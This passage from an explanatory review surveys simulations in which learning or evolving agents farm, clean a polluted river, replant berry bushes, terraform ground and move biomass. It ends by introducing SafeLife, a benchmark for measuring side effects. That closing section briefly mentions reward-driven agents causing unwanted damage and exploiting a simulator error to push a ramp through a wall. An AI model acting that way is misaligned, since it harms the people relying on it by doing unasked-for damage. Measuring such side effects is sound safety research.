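Hamon and colleagues then let the population grow and shrink. An agent whose total reward reaches an upper threshold reproduces, and a new agent with an exact copy of its network joins the next episode. An agent whose reward falls to a lower threshold dies. Only the amount of reward matters, so a successful free rider reproduces as readily as a successful farmer. The researchers capped the population at 32 to limit computation.

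With copying, farming succeeded in groups far larger than the earlier limit. When wild food was scarce and agents had long foresight, the population rose to the cap of 32, but it stayed at about 15 where farming did not emerge. The number of crop plants grew faster than a straight-line projection and kept growing after the population had reached its maximum, so the increase did not come only from having more agents. Without copying, the number of crop plants grew ever more slowly and levelled off.

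From this, Hamon and colleagues conclude that social learning acts as a firewall against cheaters. The recovery is clear, but it is less clear how copying would hold free riders back. In a field that everyone shares equally, a free rider eats as much as a farmer without the effort of farming, so its total reward is higher. A rule that copies agents by reward should therefore produce more free riders.

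For the rule to favour farmers, they must earn at least as much as the free riders who live off them. They might do so by staying next to their own plants, protecting them or harvesting them at the right moment. Deaths can also limit free riding. If too many agents stop working, the harvest falls, some agents drop below the lower threshold and die, and those that can still feed themselves remain.

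Copying may also help because newcomers no longer have to discover how to farm, which is the hardest part of the problem. A copied agent already has the skills for dealing with water, seeds and weeds, which an untrained agent in a large group would have to learn while everyone around it is changing. If large groups failed mainly because they could not discover farming, copying would restore it even if it had no effect on free riding.

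One could test these explanations by training some free riders, adding them to an established group of farmers, and comparing runs with copying on and off. If copying protects the farmers from free riders, the free riders' descendants should become rarer when it is on. If their share stays the same or rises while the crop still grows, copying must be helping mainly by spreading skill.

### Social learning or selection?

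Hamon and colleagues call the copying a minimal surrogate for social learning and connect it with the spread of farming practices among people. For comparison, *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023), a study of agents that learn from demonstrators, defines imitation as copying the main features of a demonstrator's behaviour in real time. It defines cultural transmission as how much an agent improves its score while an expert is present and after it leaves.

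The copied farmers do not fit either definition. A new agent starts with its parent's entire network, so it would have the same skills even if it never met another agent. Agents already in the population do not copy anyone, so a forager living next to a successful farmer can become a farmer only through its own trial and error.

Selection is a better description, because policies differ, new agents inherit them, and policies that earn more leave more copies while those that earn too little disappear. This selection is unusual in that the differences come from learning, and a parent passes on what it has learned during its life. By contrast, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have no rewards and change only through reproduction, mutation and selection.

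Selection by reward is a simplification. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) point out that most experiments in neuroevolution, which changes networks by mutation and selection, let agents reproduce according to how well they maximise reward within the population. Living organisms reproduce and die according to the state of their own bodies. The farming experiment falls between the two, because its reward comes from food and each agent has to pass a fixed threshold instead of outranking the others.

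The distinction affects what the recovery implies about human farming. People can see a neighbour's field and start their own within a year, but they can also learn from a neighbour to live by taking other people's crops. Social learning spreads both habits quickly, without anyone having to die or reproduce, and the experiment does not show which would become more common. It supports the narrower claim that farming can persist in a large group if successful agents pass on their whole policy and unsuccessful ones drop out.

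### What the farming world leaves out

Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that their copying rule leaves out teaching and the combination of ideas from several sources. They also note that agents cannot store food, although storage probably helps people get through lean seasons, and that the plants have no genetic variation. Farming therefore cannot breed a crop with a higher yield or one that holds on to its seeds.

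Both omissions affect what agents can gain from altering the world. Harvesting and eating are the same action here, so agents cannot save a surplus for the winter or steal one. Storage could make farming more attractive by letting agents keep a good harvest, or less attractive by letting foragers store wild food. Free riders could also take stored food.

The crop has no genetic variation, so it never adapts to its farmers. In real domestication, people change a plant over generations by choosing which seeds to sow, and the changed plant makes farming more rewarding. The simulated agents can change how many crop plants there are, where they grow and how wet the soil is, but every episode starts with the same kind of seed.

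## Cleaning a river and replanting berries

A farming agent can water a plant, wait beside it and eat it, but in the game Clean Up, agents improve the land in one place and the food grows in another, where anyone can take it. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used the game to study free riding. In a later game, Allelopathic Harvest, agents also disagree about what the improved land should look like. Both games come from DeepMind and belong to Melting Pot, a suite of more than 50 multi-agent worlds described in full in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022).

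### How waste stops the apples

Five agents share a small map with a river and an orchard some distance apart. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it picks. At every step there is a 50% chance that another square of the river fills with waste, and apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up. Agents can clear waste with a cleaning beam, which earns them nothing. They can also fine one another, which takes 1 point from the agent that issues the fine and 50 from its target. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and in training the river starts with so much waste that no apples grow.

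Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, give the growth rule. With the settings they used for learning agents, the chance that an apple appears on a bare orchard square at each step is

p = 0.03 × (0.32 − F) / 0.32

where F is the share of the river that holds waste. A clean river gives a 3% chance and a river with 16% waste gives 1.5%. At 32% or more, nothing grows.

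### What cleaning costs one agent

Suppose the orchard always has 100 bare squares, so that a clean river yields 300 apples every 100 steps. Each agent either picks all the time or spends half its time cleaning. The waste starts at the level at which apples stop growing, and each agent that cleans lowers it by 8 percentage points. Agents divide the apples in proportion to the time they spend in the orchard. These numbers are invented, except for those in the growth rule. The table shows what one of the five agents earns per 100 steps, depending on how many of the other four clean.

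| Others who clean | Apples for the agent if it only picks | Apples for the agent if it also cleans | Extra apples for the whole group if it cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 75 |
| 1 | 17 | 19 | 75 |
| 2 | 38 | 32 | 75 |
| 3 | 64 | 50 | 75 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 | 0 |

An agent benefits from cleaning only when at most one other agent cleans. A third cleaner would give up about 5 apples to add 75 to the group's harvest. Perfectly informed but selfish agents would therefore stop at two cleaners and collect half of what the orchard could produce.

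Data from people who played the game show the same pattern. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues sorted the players in each episode into those who cleaned for at least 76 steps and those who cleaned less. When nobody reached that level, players collected 110 apples each on average. A player who was the only one to reach it collected 150, so people had a reason to clean if nobody else would. When all five reached it, they collected 372 each, but a player who left the cleaning to the other four collected 466, so people also had a reason to stop once everybody else was cleaning.

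### Selfish learners and agents that dislike being ahead

Learning agents do worse than this arithmetic suggests. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues used A3C, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train groups of five agents rewarded only for apples, and the groups failed to sustain the orchard. Agents have trouble learning that cleaning leads to reward, because the apples appear later and elsewhere, and another agent may pick them first.

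The researchers then added inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards that economists had proposed to explain how people behave in laboratory games. Agent i now learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and e is a running total of each agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. The sums run over the other agents. The α term, which the researchers compare to envy, penalises an agent for having a lower total than others, and the β term, which they compare to guilt, penalises it for having a higher one.

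Suppose an agent has a recent total of 10 and its four companions each have 2. With β = 0.05, one of the values that worked best, the agent loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 at every step, so in two and a half steps it loses as much as an apple is worth. Eating less would reduce the gap, but cleaning reduces it faster because it produces apples for the others to eat.

Groups of five agents with this form of guilt kept the river clean and earned far more than selfish groups. Two of the five consistently did a large amount of the cleaning. When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that guilt works mainly by immediately alerting agents to a problem they would otherwise notice much later. Envy did not have this effect in Clean Up, because it leads agents to fine those who are ahead, which makes picking less attractive but does not make cleaning more attractive.

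The cleaning counts as emergent because the added term refers only to apples, not to waste. However, the solution works only if most of the group has the guilt penalty, because selfish agents can exploit those that do. Melting Pot tests for this kind of weakness by having trained agents play alongside agents they have never met.

Reciprocity can support cleaning as well. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), some agents learned to match how much waste another agent cleared. The agent they imitated then had a selfish reason to clean, because its effort led others to clean too. Groups with these imitators cleaned and earned much more than groups of selfish agents.

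Designers wrote all these motives by hand. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which evolution set the strength of such motives instead. Altruistic motives did not evolve when selection depended on each agent's own reward, but they could evolve when the members of a group shared an evolutionary fate.

### Reputation among agents and people

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues tested whether people's concern for what others think of them is enough to keep the river clean. Their 120 human participants played in groups of five, for seven episodes in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and each person saw only their own bar.

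The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition. Besides apples, these agents had an intrinsic reward for reputation:

rᵢ = −α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group average. α averaged 2.71 and β averaged 0.18, so the penalty for cleaning one unit less than the group average was about 15 times the penalty for cleaning one unit more. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned.

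| Average per group and episode | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Group score | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |

People played longer episodes than the agents did, and their apples grew faster, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. Being identifiable raised the score by 78% among agents and by 25% among people. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues write that anonymity destroys cooperation, but this overstates their human results, in which anonymous groups still earned 80% of what identifiable groups did.

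The agreement between agents and people is also partly built into the reward. The reputation reward depends on a record of cleaning, and the anonymous condition scrambles that record, so the agents would be expected to clean less. The reward also refers directly to cleaning, so the cleaning is not emergent in the way it was among the agents with guilt.

The way the agents organised the work is more informative, because no reward term specified it. They took turns cleaning, although they could have divided the river into territories. On a scale where 0 means one member takes every turn and 1 means all five rotate, groups of agents with identifiable members averaged 0.75 and anonymous groups 0.56. Human groups also took turns more when their members were identifiable. Among both agents and people, groups that rotated more earned more.

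Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover. When a cleaner walks back into the orchard, apples soon become scarcer unless another agent takes over the cleaning, and the others can learn to treat its return as a signal to do so. Territories are much harder to find by chance, because five agents wandering at random will hardly ever stay in five separate parts of the river.

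The reward may also have encouraged rotation among the agents. An agent's cleaning record loses half its value about 23 steps after the agent stops cleaning, so an agent that has been picking for a while falls below the average and starts to lose reward. This cannot explain the turn-taking among people, although the bars on their screens may have served as a similar reminder.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) had already reported the experiment described in the 2025 paper.

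### Fixed cleaners and newer kinds of agent

Agents can benefit unequally from a clean river. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a version with four agents, two of which always start near the waste and two near the orchard. When the agents learned to maximise the group's total reward, one of those near the waste spent most of its time cleaning, while one of those near the orchard took nearly all the apples. The total is the same whichever agent eats the apples, and an agent that starts near the waste spends less time walking to it.

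Recent work therefore also examines how groups share the benefits of cleaning, as well as whether anyone cleans. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), for example, uses Clean Up to study how a fairness objective affects performance and equality at different levels of altruism.

Other researchers have replaced the small networks that learn from scratch. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an automatic process writes programs that control the agents. According to the paper, when every agent runs the same program, cooperation results from optimising for the whole group. It is not an equilibrium between selfish individuals, because any one agent could still gain by leaving the work to the rest. Success in this setting shows that a program can organise the cleaning, but it does not resolve the original dilemma.

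*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) uses small language models as the seven players in Melting Pot's version of the game. Without further training, the models scored zero. Their original training presumably included a lot of text about pollution and shared resources, but this evidently did not help them play the game. The method then trains a separate add-on for each player. The players choose from a menu of options, which leaves less for them to discover.

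### A map that rewards a single crop

Waste keeps returning to the river, so some agent always has to clean it. In Allelopathic Harvest, a replanted bush keeps its new colour until another agent replants it or the episode ends, but agents want different colours. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, placed 24 agents on a map with 685 berry bushes, divided equally among five colours. An agent can use a planting beam to turn an unripe bush any of these colours. It earns 2 for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

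Bushes ripen faster when more bushes on the map share their colour. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, used a smaller version with a simple rule. A bush whose colour has c bushes on the map ripens at each step with probability

p = 0.0000025 × c

This version has 384 bushes, three berry colours and 16 agents. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. The table shows what the rule implies over 1,000 steps if agents eat berries as soon as they ripen and share them equally.

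| Map | Berries per agent | Reward for an agent that prefers red | Reward for an agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds of red, green and blue | 7.7 | 10 | 10 |
| Half red, half green | 11.5 | 17 | 17 |
| All red | 23 | 46 | 23 |
| All green | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| All blue | 23 | 23 | 23 |

Bushes of a single colour produce three times the harvest of an equal mixture, because each bush ripens three times as fast. An agent that prefers green earns more on an all-red map (23) than on a map that gives each side half the bushes (17). Every agent therefore has a reason to agree on one colour, but each side earns twice as much if that colour is its own favourite. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a 16-player version that doubles the constant in the rule, which speeds up the harvest without affecting these comparisons.

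Replanting adds almost nothing to the harvest when few bushes are red. On a map with bushes split equally among three colors, turning one green bush red adds only about 0.005 berries to the whole group's harvest over 1,000 steps. If 300 of the 384 bushes are already red, converting another adds 1.3 berries, but most of that gain goes to other agents. The agent that does the replanting gets only about 0.08 of a berry and loses time it could have spent eating.

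### Drift towards one colour, or a stalemate

Köster and colleagues separated these two problems by varying the starting map and the agents' colour preferences. When every bush was yellow from the start, agents with four different favourite colours learned to leave the bushes as they were and harvested as much as possible. When the map started with five colours and all the agents preferred the same one, they replanted bushes in that colour but stopped when it covered about 58% of them. Since these agents all wanted the same colour, the shortfall must come from agents leaving the replanting to others.

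Stopping at 58% greatly reduces the yield. Even under the simple rule that Vinitsky and colleagues used, a map with 58% of one colour and the rest divided among four others would yield only 38% as much as a map with a single crop. Mixing colours reduces the yield even more in the original version, because the chance of ripening there rises more than proportionally with the number of bushes.

When the map started with berries of five colours and four equal-sized groups of agents each preferred a different colour, the groups reached a stalemate. The agents replanted a great deal, often over one another's work, and harvested less than in any of the other three set-ups. They also often zapped one another, which removes the target from the game for 200 steps.

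A larger group could break the stalemate. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, each group at first planted its own favourite colour. Red, the favourite of the largest group, gradually spread. Agents that preferred blue began to plant red too, followed later by those that preferred yellow. Total replanting fell as agents stopped undoing one another's work. In other runs, a large group was necessary for a high harvest but did not guarantee one.

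The agents moved to red without planning or negotiating it. Red berries ripened a little faster because the largest group planted them, which gave others a reason to plant red too, and this made red ripen faster still. The agents made this change only by relearning their habits over many episodes. When Köster and colleagues drew the players at random from a pool of 12 networks, so that the majority taste varied between episodes, the agents did not learn to adopt the colour that suited their current group.

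Features unrelated to taste could also determine the dominant crop. With four equal groups, making one colour brighter on the screen was enough to make it dominant, because the agents' networks respond slightly more strongly to bright objects.

### When sanctions help

The agents came closer to planting a single crop when Köster and colleagues disabled zapping. Vinitsky and colleagues made zapping helpful by changing what agents use it for. In their version, an agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so others can recognise a free rider. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes the agent from the game for another 25 steps.

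Every agent sees a public record of who zapped whom and in what circumstances. A separate network in each agent learns from this record to predict whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent earns a bonus of 0.2 for zapping when the network predicts punishment and loses 0.4 for zapping when the network does not. The bonus does not depend on colour or planting, so the designers do not decide which behaviour the group will punish.

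Early in training, agents zap one another more or less by accident. If they happen to zap grey agents slightly more often, the networks learn that pattern, the bonus strengthens it, and agents are penalised more for being grey. The weak tendency grows into a social norm, a shared pattern of behaviour that the group enforces.

Over 20 training runs, agents with this design brought the dominant colour above 50% of the bushes on average and earned more reward than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The total number of zaps hardly changed, so the gain must come from whom the agents zapped and when. The design also helped in 10 runs of a modified Clean Up with two kinds of waste, where the group must choose one to clean. Agents that learned only from the zaps they witnessed still did better than ordinary learners, but by a smaller margin. In another version,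 where the predicting network never stopped learning, the agents improved quickly and then lost most of their gains.

Groups can settle on a poor norm. Some turned the map blue, which none of their members preferred. By the figures in the table above, an all-red map would double the reward of half these agents without reducing the others' reward. But a single agent that turns one blue bush red lowers the group's harvest by about 1.9 berries over 1,000 steps, gets a bush that will ripen about once in 400,000 steps, and risks a zap for planting the wrong colour. Köster and colleagues saw a similar result without such a norm. When they started agents on an all-yellow map, the agents left it yellow even though they all preferred red.

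## Evolved populations that terraform or move resources

The agents that cleaned the river and replanted the berries learned from rewards that designers had chosen. Other simulated worlds have no rewards. Agents there eat, reproduce and die, and each child inherits its parent's neural network with small random changes. Some populations that evolved this way reworked the ground or carried food from land to sea.

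### How survival trains a population

Neuroevolution changes neural networks by mutation and selection. In the simplest form, the designers write rules for how agents gain and lose energy and when they can reproduce, but don't score the agents. An agent keeps the same network from birth to death. When it reproduces, the simulation copies the network and adds a small random number to each of its weights, the numbers that determine how the agent responds to what it observes. Most mutations do nothing useful, but one that helps agents collect more food tends to spread.

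Reinforcement learning changes an agent's network many times during training and strengthens particular actions, whereas survival alone only multiplies the networks of agents that did well over their whole lives. A long delay between an alteration and its benefit therefore does not in itself prevent evolution from favoring the alteration, provided that the agent or its offspring live long enough to benefit from it. But each life yields little information, so evolution needs many lives.

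An alteration spreads when its makers leave more descendants than other agents. Suppose an agent collects 2 units of energy per step and needs 100 to have a child, so it has one every 50 steps. A mutant uses everything it collects in its first ten steps to improve the ground, and collects 2.5 units per step from then on. Its first child also arrives at step 50, and later ones arrive every 40 steps. If neighbours eat all the extra food, the mutant still collects only 2 units per step, all its children arrive ten steps late, and the habit tends to die out. But if those neighbours are its children, the extra food still helps to spread the mutation.

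Some researchers combine evolution with reinforcement learning. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), 150 agents train with PPO for 1,000 episodes, and the 10% that earn the most reward afterward become parents. Their children inherit a mutated version of the weights the parents had before training, so they have to learn for themselves. In the farming world, by contrast, a successful agent's copies kept everything it had learned from its rewards.

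Even without a reward, designers influence what evolves, because their rules determine what it takes to survive. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), for example, the energy an agent needs to stay alive rises steeply once the population passes 800 and is about 86 times higher at 2,000.

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) ran a world of this kind for a million steps without resetting it. Plants spread from other plants, so an agent that eats everything around it has to move on. An agent can reproduce once it has kept its energy above a threshold for long enough, and its child appears next to it. After a growing population had eaten most of the plants, some agents began to stay in one place and leave plants uneaten. When the researchers tested 50 evolved agents in small worlds, 9 ate less readily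 where plants were plentiful.

A child born beside its parent benefits from the plants the parent left. Hamon and colleagues suggest that this could favour restraint, but they have not tested it. The world was also hard to keep stable. In three of the five runs, the plant and agent populations grew and then collapsed.

### Changeable ground and programmable robots in JaxLife

Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *JaxLife*, gave evolving agents more direct control over the ground. Each square of their map has several properties:

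- the energy it holds, which agents can eat
- its energy gain, the amount of new energy that appears there at each step
- the energy cost of each action performed there
- one bit of information, which only robots can read or write.

Agents can spend energy to alter the ground, which Lu and colleagues call terraforming. For example, they can make a square more fertile by raising its energy gain. But every square drifts back towards a base state, which itself changes slowly. Squares that can hold a lot of energy revert fastest, so the richest land needs constant work, while changes to poorer land last longer. To illustrate with invented rates, if a square loses 1% of the remaining alteration at each step, half is left after 69 steps. At 0.1% per step, half is left after 693.

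Every action uses energy, older agents need more energy to stay alive, and an agent must have a minimum amount before it can reproduce. If all the agents die, the simulation starts again with random networks.

The robots have nearly the same actions as the agents, but they use no energy, do not reproduce and act several times per agent turn. An agent programs a robot by sending it a message. The program combines the robot's memory with messages from the two nearest agents or robots, and the result determines the robot's next action. One instruction, for example, copies the nearest message.

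Lu and colleagues prove that, on an unlimited map, the robots could carry out any computation by storing intermediate results on the ground. They also programmed robots by hand to make a region more fertile, patrol a line and push agents along. Evolution did not produce these robots, so they show only what is possible in the world.

### Stripes of fertile ground

In the run that Lu and colleagues describe in most detail, 128 agents and 32 robots lived on the map for up to 65,536 steps. At first the ground looked random. Then the agents formed diagonal stripes of food-producing ground and travelled along them. The researchers call this structure a bridge. Energy use rose sharply while the bridge was in place and fell when it collapsed.

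Lu and colleagues describe the stripes as rudimentary agriculture. As evidence of tool use, they cite robots that moved along the same stripes and, during the same period, put more effort into raising the energy gain of the ground. Robots use no energy, so an agent needs to do little more than send the message that programs them.

The researchers also tracked how much energy the agents used, how fertile the map was on average, how often agents ate and how strongly messages affected their actions, and repeated these measurements with different numbers of agents. Very small populations produced no clear patterns, while larger ones produced stripes. The map's average fertility stayed about the same with fewer than 256 agents but tended to fall with 256. At that size, energy use rose and crashed as the agents exhausted their main source of food. The agents clearly changed where food grew, but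 there is little sign that they made the map more productive overall.

The stripes may also have a simpler explanation than farming. A JaxLife agent can perform all its actions at once, so an agent that always moved diagonally, ate and raised the ground's energy gain would leave a fertile stripe without responding to the ground. A robot that copied the messages of such agents might do the same. Selection could still favour this behaviour, because the next agent to walk along the stripe would find more food.

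Lu and colleagues do not report whether agents that terraformed left more descendants than those that did not. They also do not report a run without terraforming, although they suggest disabling parts of the simulation, such as communication, in future work. They warn that results vary wildly with the starting conditions.

Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, let agents evolve in a simulated chemical medium without scoring them. The agents altered the medium by secreting chemicals. In a controlled comparison, these secretions were not enough to let the agents evolve beyond a certain level of complexity, but a different way of encoding their genes raised that limit.

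### How dead agents move biomass

JaxLife's largest population had 256 agents. Bejjani and colleagues worked with far larger populations, on maps of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares. Their largest populations averaged about 63,000 agents, but these lived in an all-ocean world and were not part of the experiments on inland trips described below.

The simulator, DIRT, runs on graphics processors. *DIRT*, by Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues, describes a world with hills, flowing water, weather and seasons, where agents can move, attack, eat, call, leave scent marks and reproduce. None of these actions digs or builds. Bejjani and colleagues used a simpler set of actions, without calls or scents.

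Their agents alter the world mainly by moving biomass, the material that bodies consist of. The total amount never changes, and biomass moves only when an agent eats it and carries it. Agents need water and a fixed amount of biomass to exist, and they must collect extra biomass before they can have a child. When an agent dies, everything it carried returns to the square where it died. Energy, by contrast, grows on uneaten biomass and disappears when an agent uses it.

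In a world with a beach, these rules can destroy a population. At the start of a run, agents on land soon die of thirst, while those in the sea multiply. Occasionally an agent wanders ashore, fails to find its way back and dies. Each such death leaves enough material on land for at least one future agent. In one run on a map of 256 by 256 squares, the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled by 50,000 steps. By 125,000 steps almost all the biomass was on land, and the last agent died at about 185,000 steps.

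These agents made a large and lasting change to their world that helped none of them. No selection pressure favoured the change, but it altered the pressures on later generations, because an agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the sea would now find plenty of food.

Such agents did evolve when the researchers added a compass, a sensor that tells an agent which of four directions it is facing. In a similar run, some agents began making inland trips, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining, at around 150,000 steps. The population then remained largely stable for the rest of the two-million-step run. The agents' networks have no memory, but an agent could make these trips simply by walking inland while it carries plenty of water and heading for the sea when it runs low.

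Miners also bring biomass back into the sea, where they have children and some of them die. This benefits agents that never go ashore. Free riders are less of a problem than in Clean Up, however, because a miner eats before anyone else can share what it carries. Selection can therefore favour mining even though other agents also benefit.

### Mining, compasses and the size of the map

Bejjani and colleagues measured mining by looking for a fall of at least 10% from the peak in uneaten biomass on land. An agent that ate inland but never returned would not cause a lasting fall, because its body would put the biomass back on land. The table gives the results of four runs for each setting on the beach map.

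| Map size (squares) | With compass: runs with mining | With compass: extinct runs | With compass: average fall in inland biomass where mining occurred | Without compass: runs with mining | Without compass: extinct runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 14.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 20.0% | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 44.5% | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 58.4% | 0 | 4 |
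| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 81.7% | 0 | 4 |

Mining was more reliable on larger maps, but it removed a smaller share of the inland biomass, probably because more of a large beach is too far from the sea for an agent to get there and back before running out of water.

The shape of the land also affected whether agents mined. On an island of 512 by 512 squares, agents mined in all four runs with a compass and in three of four without one. A compass is less important there because walking straight east or west always leads back to water. Around a lake, agents with a compass mined in only half the runs and went extinct in the other half.

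Mining could also stop and start again. In one island run, agents cleared parts of the shore until the remaining biomass was hard to reach. More agents then died on the way back, and their deaths rebuilt a wall of biomass nearer the water, which later agents mined.

Bejjani and colleagues confirmed the effects of compass and size with 192 further runs on the beach, half with a compass and half without. At any given time, mining was about 35 times as likely to begin with a compass as without one, and about 6 times as likely on a map of 512 by 512 squares as on one of 128 by 128. The survival analysis contradicts a statement in the paper that mining happens sooner in smaller worlds. In the first set of runs, the populations that mined began after about 58,000 steps on average for both of these map sizes. Small populations that might have mined later often died out first.

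The researchers argue that large worlds produce different results from the average of many small ones. They compared 4 large worlds with 16 medium-sized and 64 small ones, keeping the total area and the total number of starting agents the same. When agents had a compass, mining emerged and the population survived in every large world, while the populations of many small worlds died out.

This rules out simple averaging, but large worlds may still work in basically the same way as small ones. Suppose a small world has a 50% chance of producing miners. A world sixteen times as large is a little like sixteen small ones joined together, where a successful mutation in one part can spread to the rest. It would fail only if all sixteen parts failed, a chance of about 1 in 65,000. A surviving part can also repopulate one that has died out.

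Other results agree with this explanation. Starting a medium-sized world with 128 agents or 8,192 made little difference, because its population soon settled at a similar size. Putting biomass on more squares at the start supported larger populations and made mining more reliable. The outcome therefore probably depends on how many agents a world can sustain, and so on how many mutations can occur. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that a larger population is "less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on".

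### Shelters inherited from parents

The beach shows that an altered world can either kill later generations or feed them. Inheriting an altered world is called ecological inheritance, a concept that Laland and colleagues credit to the biologist John Odling-Smee. In *Evolution of Complex Niche-Constructing Behaviors and Ecological Inheritance of Adaptive Structures*, Chiba, Suzuki and Arita (2020) built a world in which they could turn this inheritance on and off to isolate its effect.

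The world is a vertical slice of ground with simulated gravity and friction. A round prey animal, controlled by an evolved neural network, can roll left or right and place boxes and boards around itself. A predator with a fixed program chases it and jumps over obstacles. Each prey faces the predator alone for 200 seconds.

Chiba and colleagues did use a score to select parents, so this is not evolution by survival alone:

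fitness = 10 − c − (d − d_f)/d

c is the number of times the predator catches the prey, d is the distance between them at the start, and d_f is the distance at the end. The last term applies only if they end up closer than they began. A prey caught once that ends at half the original distance scores 8.5. The formula has no term for boxes, boards or shelters, so whatever the prey builds is emergent.

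Over 3,000 generations of 40 prey, with no inheritance of objects or places, three main designs evolved:

- *Shell*: the prey stays where it is and encloses itself in objects.
- *Barnacle*: the prey moves to the left and uses the ground there as part of its enclosure.
- *Wall*: the prey puts a barrier between itself and the predator.

More material allowed better protection. Average fitness was 6.61 with up to 10 objects and 9.07 with up to 40. Designs varied most with up to 30, when all three evolved.

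The researchers then let children inherit their parents' objects, their parents' final position, or both. Each inherited object had either a 1% or a 10% chance of disappearing between generations.

Inheriting only the objects lowered fitness. The child started at the usual place, outside the shelter its parent had sealed, and could not get in. The limit on objects may have made this worse, because it applied to every object in the field and the prey could not remove any. A child that inherited the maximum number of objects could not have built its own shelter.

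Inheriting only the parent's position gave the highest fitness, apparently because it put the child in a good place to build. Children that inherited both the position and the objects did better than those that inherited only the objects, because they began life inside the shelter. They still had to repair it, since objects disappeared and the predator could damage the rest. Shells made up more of the successful structures in these populations, whereas populations that inherited only the position built mostly barnacle shelters.

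A shelter that helps its builder can therefore harm the builder's child, depending on where the child starts. In an earlier model from the same group, creatures had to place objects to cross two valleys. Their fitness was lowest when inherited objects disappeared at an intermediate rate, because a bridge that worked for one generation could be an unreliable obstacle for the next.

### Extinction in one niche and in many

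In the simulation by Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, whole populations alter the same niches, whereas the prey in that experiment never had to share what they inherited. A child can live in any niche whose conditions suit its genes, rather than inheriting its parent's place. Individuals have no neural network. Besides the gene for improving or degrading a niche, they have three that set the conditions they prefer, how far conditions can differ from these before they die, and how quickly their genes mutate.

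The change that has built up in a niche by generation g is

b_g = 0.5 × b_{g−1} + A_g

where A_g is the sum of everything that individuals add or take away in that generation. If they add 0.1 each time, b approaches 0.2, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If they then switch to taking away 0.1, b falls to 0 in one generation and eventually approaches −0.2. The starting quality of the central niche is 0.6, so this is a large swing. Individuals that had adapted to the better conditions may not survive it.

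With only one niche, all the agents' changes add up in the same place, and the agents cannot move elsewhere. All ten populations died out, five after lowering the niche's quality and five after raising it.

In Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's simulations, mass extinctions were less common with more niches but still occurred in 4 of 10 runs with 20 niches, 3 of 10 with 50, and 2 of 10 with 100. Their conclusion that populations fail to coordinate and go extinct only when there is a single niche is therefore too strong.

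In these runs, individuals competed to reproduce across the whole world. When they competed separately within each niche, individuals in the same niche altered it in much more similar ways. They generally improved the northern niches and degraded the southern ones. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier suggest that this coordination was possible because individuals kept to a few niches. An individual that could live almost anywhere would have altered many niches at once and made each one harder for other individuals to predict.

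## Damage done on the way to a goal in SafeLife

The evolved agents that died on the beach moved biomass out of their population's reach and gained nothing by it. Agents trained on a reward can also change their world for no benefit while pursuing that reward. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and the designer did not want. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a set of simulated worlds to measure how many side effects agents cause. These agents do their damage with ordinary moves, in a world where small changes can spread, and do not need a simulator error like the one that let hiders push a ramp through a wall.

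### A world of living cells

SafeLife runs on the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is alive or dead. At each step, a cell's eight neighbours determine what happens to it:

- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and any other live cell dies.

These rules produce patterns that stay still, patterns that oscillate and patterns that travel across the grid.

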